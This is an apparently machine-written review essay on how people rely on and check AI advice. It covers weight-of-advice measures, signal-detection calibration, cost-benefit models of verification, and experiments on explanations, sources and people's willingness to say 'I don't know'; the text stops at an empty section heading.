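# Friction, perceived cost and the calibration of human trust in AI advice

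## How reliance on advice is measured, and what good calibration means

Anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot almost any question and get a fluent answer within seconds, often without paying. Research on reliance studies whether people then act on the answer, ignore it, or blend it with what they already thought. The field grew out of older work on how people take advice from one another and how operators use automated machinery. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) dates the surge of studies on AI advice to around 2020. Friction is any step, delay or effort placed between a person and an AI's output, or between the output and acting on it.

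The practical question is whether people weigh an answer less carefully when it arrives at once and takes no effort to get, and whether adding some effort helps. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gives some cause for worry, as it reports that people who can consult an AI are less likely to decline to answer, even when its advice is wrong. Whether effort helps is harder to settle, because an obstacle might make people accept less of everything the AI offers, or it might make them better at rejecting wrong advice while still accepting correct advice. A drop in acceptance is easy to mistake for better judgment, and telling them apart requires careful measurement.

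### The judge-advisor experiment

The standard way to measure reliance on advice is the judge-advisor experiment, in which a participant (the "judge") makes an estimate, sees one from a human or machine advisor, and then makes a final estimate. In *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, Gino (2008) asked students to date fifteen events in American history, then asked for the same dates again, this time offering them another student's guess at each. Students earned 40 cents for every answer within ten years of the truth. She was studying the paid-advice effect, the finding that people give more weight to advice they paid for than to equally good free advice, but researchers can use the same design to study almost any question about what makes advice persuasive.

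The usual result of such an experiment is a number called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a judge first estimates 100, is advised 200, and settles on 150. She has moved 50 of the 100 units toward the advice, so the weight she gave it is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it.

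The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. It also uses absolute distances, so it doesn't distinguish moving toward the advice from moving away from it. A judge who starts at 100, hears 200 and drops to 50 scores 0.5, the same as one who rises to 150. In Gino's example, someone who says 1970, hears 1965 and changes to 1980 scores 2. She recorded any value above 1 as 1, which counts this person as having fully adopted the advice despite moving away from it. Values above 1 made up only 3% of the cases in her first experiment, and her results held when she dropped them.

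An average can hide how individuals responded to advice. A mean weight of 0.4 could describe a group in which everyone moved two-fifths of the way toward the advice, or one in which 40% copied it and the rest ignored it. This difference matters when studying whether people can tell good advice from bad.

With human advisors, judges typically move less than halfway toward the advice. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) cites an early review that put the usual weight on advice at 0.2 to 0.3 and a later meta-analysis that put it at 0.39. Gino lists three explanations that psychologists have offered: people know the reasons behind their own opinion but can't see the advisor's, they anchor on their first estimate and adjust too little, or they think their own opinions are better. Yaniv (2012) notes that people give outside opinions about the same total weight whether they receive two,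 four or eight.

Some of this may not carry over to chatbots. A chatbot usually gives reasons with its answer, often at length, so the advisor's thinking is no longer hidden, or no longer seems to be. Also, a person who asks before forming a view has no initial opinion to anchor on.

Researchers call discounting a mistake because of a piece of arithmetic. Treat each estimate as the truth plus a random error, and suppose the judge's error and the advisor's are independent and have the same variance, σ². A final estimate that puts weight w on the advice then has an error variance of

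(1 − w)²σ² + w²σ²

which is smallest at w = 0.5, where it equals σ²/2. Averaging two equally informed guesses halves the variance. If the truth in the example above is 170, the judge's 100 misses by 70, the advisor's 200 misses by 30, and the midpoint misses by only 20. Even when both guesses fall on the same side of the truth, the midpoint's miss is just the average of the two, so somebody with no idea which guess is better loses nothing, on average, by splitting the difference. What averaging can't remove is a bias that both parties share.

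The assumption that the judge and advisor are equally informed often won't hold when the advisor is an AI. The best weight on the advice rises to 0.8 if the advisor's errors are typically half the size of the judge's, and falls to 0.2 if they are typically twice the size. A weight of 0.5 on an AI's estimate could therefore be far too low or far too high, depending on how good the AI is at that kind of question.

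In Liu and Sinchaisri's *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants forecast figures for a city's services, saw numerical advice, and forecast again. When participants were given two AI recommendations, they kept roughly one-third of the weight on their own first forecast. Three equally good, independent forecasts should each get a third of the weight, so participants appear not to have discounted the advice. But whether a third was the right amount depends on how accurate each of the three forecasts was.

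### Reliance, and the two ways it fails

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is the behavior of acting on advice. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A clerk with a deadline, for example, may follow software she doesn't trust much. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on the subject and warn that high trust ratings are weak evidence that people relied on the system at the right moments. Lower trust scores alone therefore don't show that a warning label helps people decide when to rely on a system.

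Overreliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Calibrated reliance, which much of the literature calls "appropriate reliance", means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Nobody does this perfectly, so in practice calibration is a matter of degree.

Many questions call for a choice instead of a number, so the weight of advice can't be used to measure reliance on them. Researchers often count how frequently people agree with the AI, or how frequently they switch to its answer after seeing it. Raees and Papangelis object that neither count considers whether the AI was right. Agreement can also overstate reliance, because people may have already reached the same answer. An older scoring scheme that the review describes counts it as overreliance when a person picks a wrong option, sees the AI pick it too,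 and sticks with it, even though the advice changed nothing.

In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues introduced a newer pair of measures based only on cases where the advice could have made a difference. Well-calibrated people score high on both. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

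### Three interfaces

A made-up example shows why less trust is not the same as better calibration. An AI gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. Three versions of its interface lead users to treat those answers differently.

| Interface | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
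| A | 76 | 19 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| B | 60 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| C | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 90% |

Users of interface A accept nearly every answer. Interface B, perhaps by showing a stern notice that AI makes mistakes, reduces acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same proportion. Someone who measured only overreliance would report progress, since B's users accept 15 wrong answers and A's accept 19. But B's users also reject 16 more right answers, and the answers they accept are no more likely to be right than those A's users accept, just as if they had rejected answers at random. Only interface C's users distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They accept more answers than B's users do (80 against 75), but fewer wrong ones.

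B could still be worth having if accepting one error does more than four times the harm of losing one good answer, as it might with drug doses. This would justify general caution in dangerous settings, but that caution shouldn't be counted as an improvement in anyone's judgment.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, put numbers on this distinction with signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Let H be the share of right advice that people accept and F the share of wrong advice they accept, and let z turn a share into its position on a standard bell curve. Then

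d′ = z(H) − z(F)

measures discrimination, while

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

measures the general leaning, with negative values for people inclined to accept. For interface A, H and F are both 0.95, so d′ is zero. For B they are both 0.75, and d′ is zero again; only c has moved, from about −1.6 to −0.7. For C, with 0.9 and 0.4, d′ is about 1.5.

Real users fall well short of C in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, which cover over 41,000 decisions on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin lesions to spotting fake hotel reviews. When the AI was right and contradicted a person's wrong answer, people adopted its answer 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and contradicted a right answer, they kept their own 80% of the time. Those rates give a d′ of only about 0.4. They also imply that, in every hundred cases, people missed about 14 chances to be corrected and were misled about 3 times.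 Making all advice harder to accept would have misled people less often but increased the number of missed corrections, which were already the larger loss.

The same balance may not hold for chatbots. Several of the AI advisors in those datasets were simple classifiers that offered a label or a probability, and people can probably resist a bare label more easily than three confidently worded paragraphs.

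In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) split the points that people lose into "reliance loss", which comes from accepting too much or too little overall, and "discrimination loss", which comes from accepting the wrong items. Interface B, for example, gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. If users score one point for each right answer they accept and each wrong answer they reject, a person who could tell them apart perfectly would accept 80 and score 100. If that person could accept only 75, they would score 95. B's users also accept 75 but score 65, so 5 of their 35 missing points are reliance loss and 30 are discrimination loss.

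Guo and colleagues applied their version of this split to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations failed to improve results because they made people rely too much on the AI. The reanalysis found that people did accept more advice than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little, and the large loss came from poor discrimination. The reanalysis compared people with a very well-informed ideal decision-maker, but its conclusions also held against a less demanding benchmark.

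All these measures need a first answer to compare with the last one, so 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked people to decide before seeing the advice. Few people do this in everyday use. Committing to an answer first is also a well-known form of cognitive forcing, which means using interface steps that make people reason before they accept an answer. The usual way of measuring reliance therefore adds some friction, and may well understate how much people rely on AI when they aren't asked for their own answer first.

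Reliance is even harder to measure in conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a chatbot's answer may be partly right, that users accept only some of its sentences, and that influence builds up over many turns with no single moment of acceptance. Questions about careers or relationships may have no correct answer to score against. The researchers suggest planting known errors in controlled studies and tracking whether people check what they read. For now, the clearest findings come from questions with definite answers.

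### Kinds of cost

In this field, "cost" refers to several things that act at different points. Money and the effort of asking come before the answer. They can change which questions people bring to an AI, and perhaps how they feel about the answers, but neither is evidence of whether a given answer is right. Even a tiny effort can matter. When access to one of the AI advisors took an extra action in Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment, some participants never sought its advice, and others tried to get it and failed.

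While people wait for an answer, they may infer something from the delay, use the time to think, or look at another tab.

Checking takes effort after the answer arrives. This effort is unusual because the person learns something about that particular answer, for example by opening the cited source or redoing the calculation. People may reasonably skip the check if it takes longer than the question seems worth.

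Lastly, designers can impose effort on purpose, for example with a forced pause, a warning, or a confirmation prompt, which requires the user to approve an AI's action before it goes ahead. If every output requires the same effort, that effort doesn't indicate which outputs are wrong, so any gain in discrimination must come from how people use the extra time.

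## When checking an answer is worth the effort

Checking takes time, and most of what a good AI produces is fine, so it makes no sense to check everything. A simple rule picks out the answers that deserve it. Suppose a person will act on an answer unless she finds a mistake in it. On average, she gains by checking when

p × L × d > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, L is the loss if she acts on a wrong answer, d is the chance that a check finds the error, and c is the cost of checking. The left-hand side is the average loss that a check prevents.

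Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot how much flooring to order. A wrong figure would cost her $100, the chatbot gets calculations like this wrong 5% of the time, and redoing the calculation would catch a mistake 80% of the time. Checking therefore saves her an average of 0.05 × $100 × 0.8 = $4. If she values her time at $40 an hour, checking is worthwhile if it takes less than six minutes.

If a better model brings p down to 1%, the saving falls to 80 cents, which justifies only 72 seconds of checking. A three-minute check that was worth doing with the old model is no longer worth doing with the new one. So as an AI improves, it makes sense to check it less, and people then catch a smaller share of the errors it still makes.

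Checks may also get worse as errors get rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of human review in high-stakes fields, cites research showing that inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets. If d fell to 0.5 in the flooring example, the check would be worth 45 seconds.

In practice, people also choose how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this with a formula from search theory, in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), and κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Each extra minute finds less than the one before, so a sensible person stops when another minute costs more than it saves. With L now measured in minutes, and R the minutes needed to fix an error once she finds it, the best checking time is

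V = κ ln(p / p†), where p† = κ / (L − R)

If the AI's error rate is below p†, checking doesn't pay at all. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10, and an error that slips through costs 600, so p† is about 0.85%. The formula then gives these results:

| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Work with an error left in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
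| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 50 seconds | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

Cutting the AI's error rate from 10% to 1% doesn't reduce the errors in the finished work, because the person uses the whole improvement to save time. The exact match between the first three rows depends on the assumed search curve, and Lijo finds that the figure changes under other curves.

If errors become quicker to find, so that κ falls to 2.5 minutes, someone using the 5% model should check for about 6 minutes instead of 9, and will miss half as many errors.

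### Free answers and limited time

The rule does not include the price of asking. That money is already spent when the answer arrives, so the reasons for checking are the same whether the person paid nothing or $50. Price would matter only if more expensive answers were more accurate, which would change p.

When AI answers are free, people can collect more of them than they have time to check. Someone with an hour for checking can spend six minutes on each of ten answers, but only 18 seconds on each of 200. Spreading the hour evenly over 200 answers could be close to useless, since 18 seconds is barely enough to open a source. Time spent on one answer is also time she can't spend finding errors in another, so she does best to check only the answers where a minute prevents the most loss.

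Employers face the same limit. *Flow-by-Flow* cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that supervisors need more pay to stay vigilant as an AI gets more accurate, and adds that even motivated supervisors can review only a limited amount. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that in regulated firms, the cost of checking AI output limits what can be deployed more than the error rate does. Copying details out of forms is slow to do but quick to check, so a tool can pay for itself even if someone reviews every output. In work that depends on judgment, checking can cost nearly as much as deciding.

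Lijo illustrates how long checking takes with figures from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review an attempt at it. If an expert reviewed everything, even an instant, flawless AI could therefore make this work no more than 3.7 times faster.

### Whether explanations and sources make checking cheaper

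Designers have long hoped that explanations would help people catch more of an AI's errors. In early experiments, explanations often left overreliance unchanged or made it worse, and many researchers blamed mental shortcuts. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggested that people were reasonably choosing not to work through the explanations. In many of those experiments, doing so took about as much effort as doing the task itself.

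They tested this with mazes in five studies with 731 participants in total. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's suggestion. Others also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. Following a highlighted line is much easier than solving a large maze, but barely easier than solving a tiny one.

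In the first study, the highlighted route made no clear difference on small or medium mazes, but on the largest, which were 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance on the AI. Accuracy on those mazes also rose, whereas becoming warier of all the AI's suggestions would probably have lowered it, because the AI was usually right.

The team then directly varied how much effort checking took. When they wrote the route out as a list ("left, up, right"), people overrelied more than with the highlighted version, and about as much as with no explanation. When they colored the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. Raising the reward for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, as the L in the rule predicts. In the last study, people gave up more of their pay to get explanations when the mazes were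 harder or the explanations were easier to follow.

Mazes, however, are a very favorable case because a highlighted route is a complete proof that anyone can check by eye. Most explanations instead offer reasons that may or may not be good. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification however the AI explains itself.

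That may be why a 2024 experiment by Butz and co-authors, with 200 participants, found the opposite pattern. Its explanations showed which features of a case had influenced the AI, and they reduced overreliance on the AI in easy decisions but not in hard ones. A list of features doesn't prove that an answer is right, but it can help people who already know enough to see that the AI has weighed the features badly. People are more likely to know enough when the decision is easy.

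Chatbots explain their answers by default, and many add links to sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues separated the effects of explanations and sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them a fictional chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
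|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

In the first row, people agreed more with wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, an improvement in discrimination that a general warning can't provide. However, the sources in this experiment were all real and relevant, while chatbots sometimes cite sources that are fake or irrelevant.

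Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link, and only 45 opened at least one every time they could. When people opened a source, they spent 2.1 minutes on the question instead of 1.1, and they rejected a wrong answer 37% of the time instead of 24%. People chose whether to click, so these differences are only a rough guide to the effect of clicking. But if an extra minute raises the chance of catching an error by 13 percentage points, 5% of answers are wrong, and time is worth $40 an hour, then the minute is worth spending only when an error would cost more than about $100. For most everyday questions, ignoring the links seems reasonable.

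That calculation counts only the errors a check catches, but checking can also stop someone from rejecting a right answer. People who opened a source were also more likely to accept a right answer (82% against 75%), and if the AI is right 95% of the time, there are 19 times as many right answers as wrong ones. The calculation therefore undervalues checking for people who tend to distrust AI.

People seem to check evidence more often when it is easier to reach. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users of several chatbots hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT's users did so most, hovering over about 22% of references and clicking on about 12%. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a study whose interface put two passages of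 evidence one click away each. In that study, 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three never opened any. Convenience can't explain the whole difference, since those participants were doing a fact-checking task and had to accept or decline each verdict.

People may not check an answer even when checking takes little effort. Some of the wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment had explanations that contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83% when it was consistent.

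Extra information can also make people think they needn't check an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing how unsure an AI is. People checked least when the display marked uncertainty about the relations between things, and one said the tool already seemed to summarize everything important. But they agreed with the AI most when the display marked uncertainty word by word, so how often people agree with an AI is a poor guide to how much they check it.

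### Misjudging the chance of an error

Nobody using a chatbot knows p. One user interviewed for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said he is more likely to verify an answer when a mistake would matter more and when the answer seems illogical, which is close to the rule. Others said they check when something seems strange. This works only if wrong answers look strange, but chatbots' mistakes often read as smoothly as the rest of their writing.

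A confidence rating might help people estimate p more accurately, if they understood the rating. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users about such ratings. One said a rating would help him decide how much research to do himself, as designers would want. Another thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, so she wouldn't have to. The same researchers surveyed 1,000 American users, most of whom said they verify answers at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or looking at sources. In their experiment with 5,151 people, ratings and source labels had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy an answer seemed, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

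In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 participants six questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them, let them use any other source, and logged the websites they visited. Some participants checked every answer, while others checked none. Whether they checked depended mostly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and much less on the particular answer.

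This result fits poorly with the cost-benefit account, which predicts that people will check some answers and not others. But participants had little reason to be selective, because the stakes were the same for every question and they earned 10 pence for each one they answered. The result does suggest that people have one estimate of p for chatbots in general and don't adjust it much from answer to answer.

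A general estimate does the most damage on hard questions. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and staff at a German campus over six months. Accuracy fell from 95% on the simplest problem to 48% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, participants' belief that the solution was correct exceeded actual accuracy by about 35 percentage points, while their confidence that they could prove it was 14 points below that belief. Some people evidently believed answers they knew they couldn't verify. Each round had only 21 to 36 participants and there was no comparison group, so the study can't show that using AI caused any of this.

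In Lijo's model, trusting an AI too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. With the numbers used earlier and an AI that errs more than about 8.5% of the time, someone who overestimates its reliability tenfold saves 12 minutes of work per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are found. Someone who underestimates its reliability tenfold loses only 7 minutes.

Lijo compares this with an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave business consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants who had GPT-4 and some training in prompting finished in 26 minutes, compared with 38 for those working alone, but only 60% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those working alone. Using GPT-4 saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have decided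 that a mistake in an experiment didn't matter. The published data aren't enough to tell which.

### Losses that fall on someone else

The rule describes what is best for a person who bears the whole loss. Suppose an error costs a firm $100, but the employee who lets it through suffers only the equivalent of $10. With p at 0.05 and d at 0.8, the firm would want her to spend up to six minutes checking, but it would be in her own interest to spend no more than 36 seconds.

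*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who choose whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. Workers who are good at spotting errors become more valuable to their employer. Those who are bad at it may hand over tasks they used to do well and check little or nothing, even though they know exactly how reliable the AI is. A more capable AI can make this worse because more of them may delegate. Even a small improvement in the AI can make a worker switch suddenly to delegating, because it may be enough to make that the better option for the worker. In the model, paying workers for checking that the employer can observe makes more of them check.

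Academic references may be a real example of this. Finding out whether a cited paper exists usually takes about a minute, and *GhostCite* (2026) reports that, of 75 researchers who use AI, 31 often come across invented citations. Even so, 39 of the 94 authors in its survey paste in reference details without checking them, and 23 of 30 reviewers don't check references thoroughly. One reason may be that a false reference mostly wastes the time of later readers. Habit probably plays a part too, since 80% of the reviewers said they had never suspected a fake reference in a submission.

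### Errors the checker cannot see

Sometimes d is low however long a person looks. *VArify* (Lee, Lam et al., 2026) studied a chatbot that answers questions about food from a large database of scientific findings and shows the facts it retrieved. When someone asked why spinach is good for gout, the system recognized "gout" but not "spinach" as something to look up. The only sign of the error was a missing row in a table. Food scientists who tried a better interface caught some of these gaps from their own expertise, but nobody could catch an omission if the missing fact wasn't on the screen and they didn't already know it.

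Huang and colleagues illustrate how low d can be with records from one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases. The clinician got 17 fully right alone and 15 with the AI, while the AI alone got 14. The clinician spent 117 seconds on each case with the AI, compared with 173 without it. By their calculation, the clinician spotted only about 9% of the AI's errors and corrected fewer than half of those. These are tiny differences from a single person, but they show that someone can spend nearly two minutes reviewing an answer and still catch few of its errors.

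Asking a second AI is a low-effort way to look for errors that a person would miss. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search did not. But two systems can make the same mistake, and *Flow-by-Flow* points out that whoever is accountable for the result still has to verify the second system's work.

Under the rule, checking isn't worth the effort when d is close to zero, even if the stakes are enormous, because the check would achieve almost nothing. The answer may still be unsafe to use. The rule assumes that people act on an answer unless they find a mistake, but someone who couldn't recognize a wrong drug dose shouldn't act on one from a chatbot just because it looked fine. She would do better to ask a pharmacist.

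## What changes when an AI answer is always at hand

People who can't check an answer can still suspend judgment, by leaving a question blank or saying "I don't know", which keeps them from acting on guesses. Chatbots may make it harder to suspend judgment. Steven Shaw of the Wharton business school points out in *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (Wharton Executive Education, 2026) that a human expert knows one field and isn't always available, whereas an AI will answer on any subject at any time, usually without sounding unsure.

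### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 participants for *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as what Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway* or what pet Asenath has in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. Few people remember these details, and little online text describes them, so a model trained mostly on text tends to invent an answer. The researchers chose the model Step 3.5 Flash, which got nearly all the questions wrong. At different times it answered that Asenath's pet was a monkey, a falcon or a dove, but she has a cat.

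The researchers randomly chose which participants could consult the AI, and let everyone decline any question. In Study 1a, people without the AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could ask it declined 6%. The AI failed to answer about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b replaced it with recorded answers from the same model. The gap grew, with people declining 44% of the questions without the AI's answers and 3% with access to them.

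Later experiments added payments for some participants, who earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. The table shows the results as shares of all questions.

| Study | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
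| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People without AI declined to answer least often in Study 2, which asked them to rate their confidence after every question. The researchers suspect that the ratings encouraged guessing, and they dropped them from the later studies.

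The last two columns are more worrying than the fall in "I don't know". With no money at stake, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% across the studies, so people must have given up answers they would have got right alone. If they had used the AI only where they would otherwise have said "I don't know", the share would not have fallen. In Study 4, someone who copied every suggestion would have scored between 6% and 11%, because a few of the recorded answers happened to match ones that the researchers accepted (one said the turtle in *Momo* was green). Participants with no money at stake scored 7%, about what they would have scored by copying nearly every suggestion.

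They were also much surer of themselves. In Study 2, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues expected that money would make people decline to answer more often, and that access to AI would weaken this effect. They found no sign of the weakening. Money raised the rate of declining by a few percentage points at most with AI, and by up to nine without it. It didn't come close to undoing the effect of the AI, even though participants would have lost nothing by leaving all six questions blank. In all three studies with money at stake, participants with AI lost an average of 36 to 39 cents over the six questions, while those without it lost 3 to 7 cents.

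The confidence ratings may explain this. When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one costs, it makes sense to answer if you think you're more than 50% likely to be right. In Study 2, average confidence among people with money at stake was 73.5 with AI and 37.7 without it. Given their confidence, it therefore made sense for most people with AI to answer, but that confidence was misplaced. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that seeing a fluent answer lowers people's threshold for how much they need to know before responding. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the threshold didn't change and people thought the AI was right. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments can't establish the mechanism, but it matters in practice. Reminding people that they may say "I don't know" would help if their threshold had dropped, but it wouldn't do much for people who are sure of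 a wrong answer.

### Removing the click

In the first four experiments, participants had to click to see the AI's answer. In Study 4, it appeared automatically beside every question, as AI summaries now do above search results. This is the closest either of the main studies in this section comes to varying friction, and the results changed little. Between Studies 3 and 4, the share of questions that people with AI declined fell from 2% to 1% without money at stake and from 8% to 7% with it. Accuracy was slightly lower in Study 4, but the two studies recruited participants separately, so small differences between them are weak evidence of an effect.

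There wasn't much room for a bigger effect, because participants in Study 3 had already clicked on 88% of the questions when no money was at stake and on 76% when it was. One click is too small an obstacle to stop many people from asking, and the comparison can't show what a larger obstacle would do. But it does suggest that people who never asked for an AI's opinion are about as likely to adopt it as people who did.

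### "Cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates a narrow task, such as arithmetic to a calculator, but still directs the reasoning. The term is part of a theory that adds AI, as "System 3", to Daniel Kahneman's fast, intuitive System 1 and slow, deliberate System 2. Their experimental results are interesting whether or not one accepts the theory.

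Across three experiments, 1,372 people solved seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much as they liked. Instructions hidden from the participants made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, at random, with a short justification either way.

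In Study 1, a laboratory study of 359 people, participants with access to the chatbot opened it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. Participants with access solved 71.0% of the puzzles when the AI was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, compared with 45.8% for those without the chatbot.

The 79.8% figure overstates how gullible people were. The AI's wrong answers were mistakes that people tend to make by themselves, so some of those who "followed" it would have given the same answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% measures the harm better, but it averages over everyone with access, including people who never opened the chatbot. If the chatbot affected only those who opened it, a wrong answer lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points, and a right one raised it by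 about 46.

The experiments also cannot show how much thinking people did before they agreed with the AI. Shaw and Nave pooled the cases in which someone consulted the AI and it was wrong. They classed 73.2% of these cases as surrender because the person gave the AI's answer. Someone who worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and then saw that the AI had given the same answer would count the same as someone who copied it at a glance.

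In Study 2, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They opened the AI slightly less often than those without the time limit (49.9% of the time against 53.9%). On a puzzle without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, it cut accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the AI was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when the AI was wrong. Rushed people with a correct AI still did far better than unhurried people with no AI, although these frequent users had selected themselves.

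In Study 1, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

### How careless were they?

Shaw's figures suggest that using the AI was a good idea, although he told Knowledge at Wharton that people's readiness to surrender was "pretty shocking". The chatbot in Study 1 was wrong about half the time, but people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people without it. If users' accuracy rises linearly with the AI's reliability, access would have helped as long as the AI was right more than 36% of the time.

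Current chatbots do much better than that on most questions. If people consulted an AI that was right 95% of the time, and followed its right and wrong answers at the rates from Study 1, they would accept about 4 wrong answers and reject about 7 right ones out of every 100. Behavior that looks reckless with the experimental AI would then lead to more mistakes from distrust than from trust. Shaw and Nave write that surrender isn't inherently irrational, since deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice. Confidence is a clearer problem. With access to AI, it rose from 65.3% to 77.0%, about twice as much as accuracy did.

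The neuroscience website BrainFacts describes an example with a more accurate AI in *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*. With the AI's help, the accuracy of 40 clinicians reading knee scans rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, though almost half of their remaining mistakes came from going along with the AI.

The participants may have been delegating sensibly, because they didn't know that the AI was nearly always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that its errors rule out this explanation, but the participants had probably used chatbots that usually get simple factual questions right, and they had no sign that this one was different. When the researchers put the same six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the question about Monica's car wrong but often answered the others correctly. Someone who copied from one of those models would probably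 have beaten the 27.5% that people managed alone.

The film questions do show that people didn't notice when they had reached a subject the AI handles badly. That fits Yazan and colleagues' earlier finding that people's checking depends more on their general trust in chatbots than on the particular answer. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has yet tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces people's "I don't know" answers to the same degree.

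Both studies also compare having an AI with not having one. The AI was free for everyone who could use it, so neither study can show whether people deferred *because* the answers were free. To test that, researchers would have to give different groups the same answers but vary the price or the effort needed to get them. It would also help to tell some participants that the answers came from a friend or a search engine. Without that comparison, the results might apply to confident answers from any source, with AI being only the most convenient one.

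### Paying people to be right

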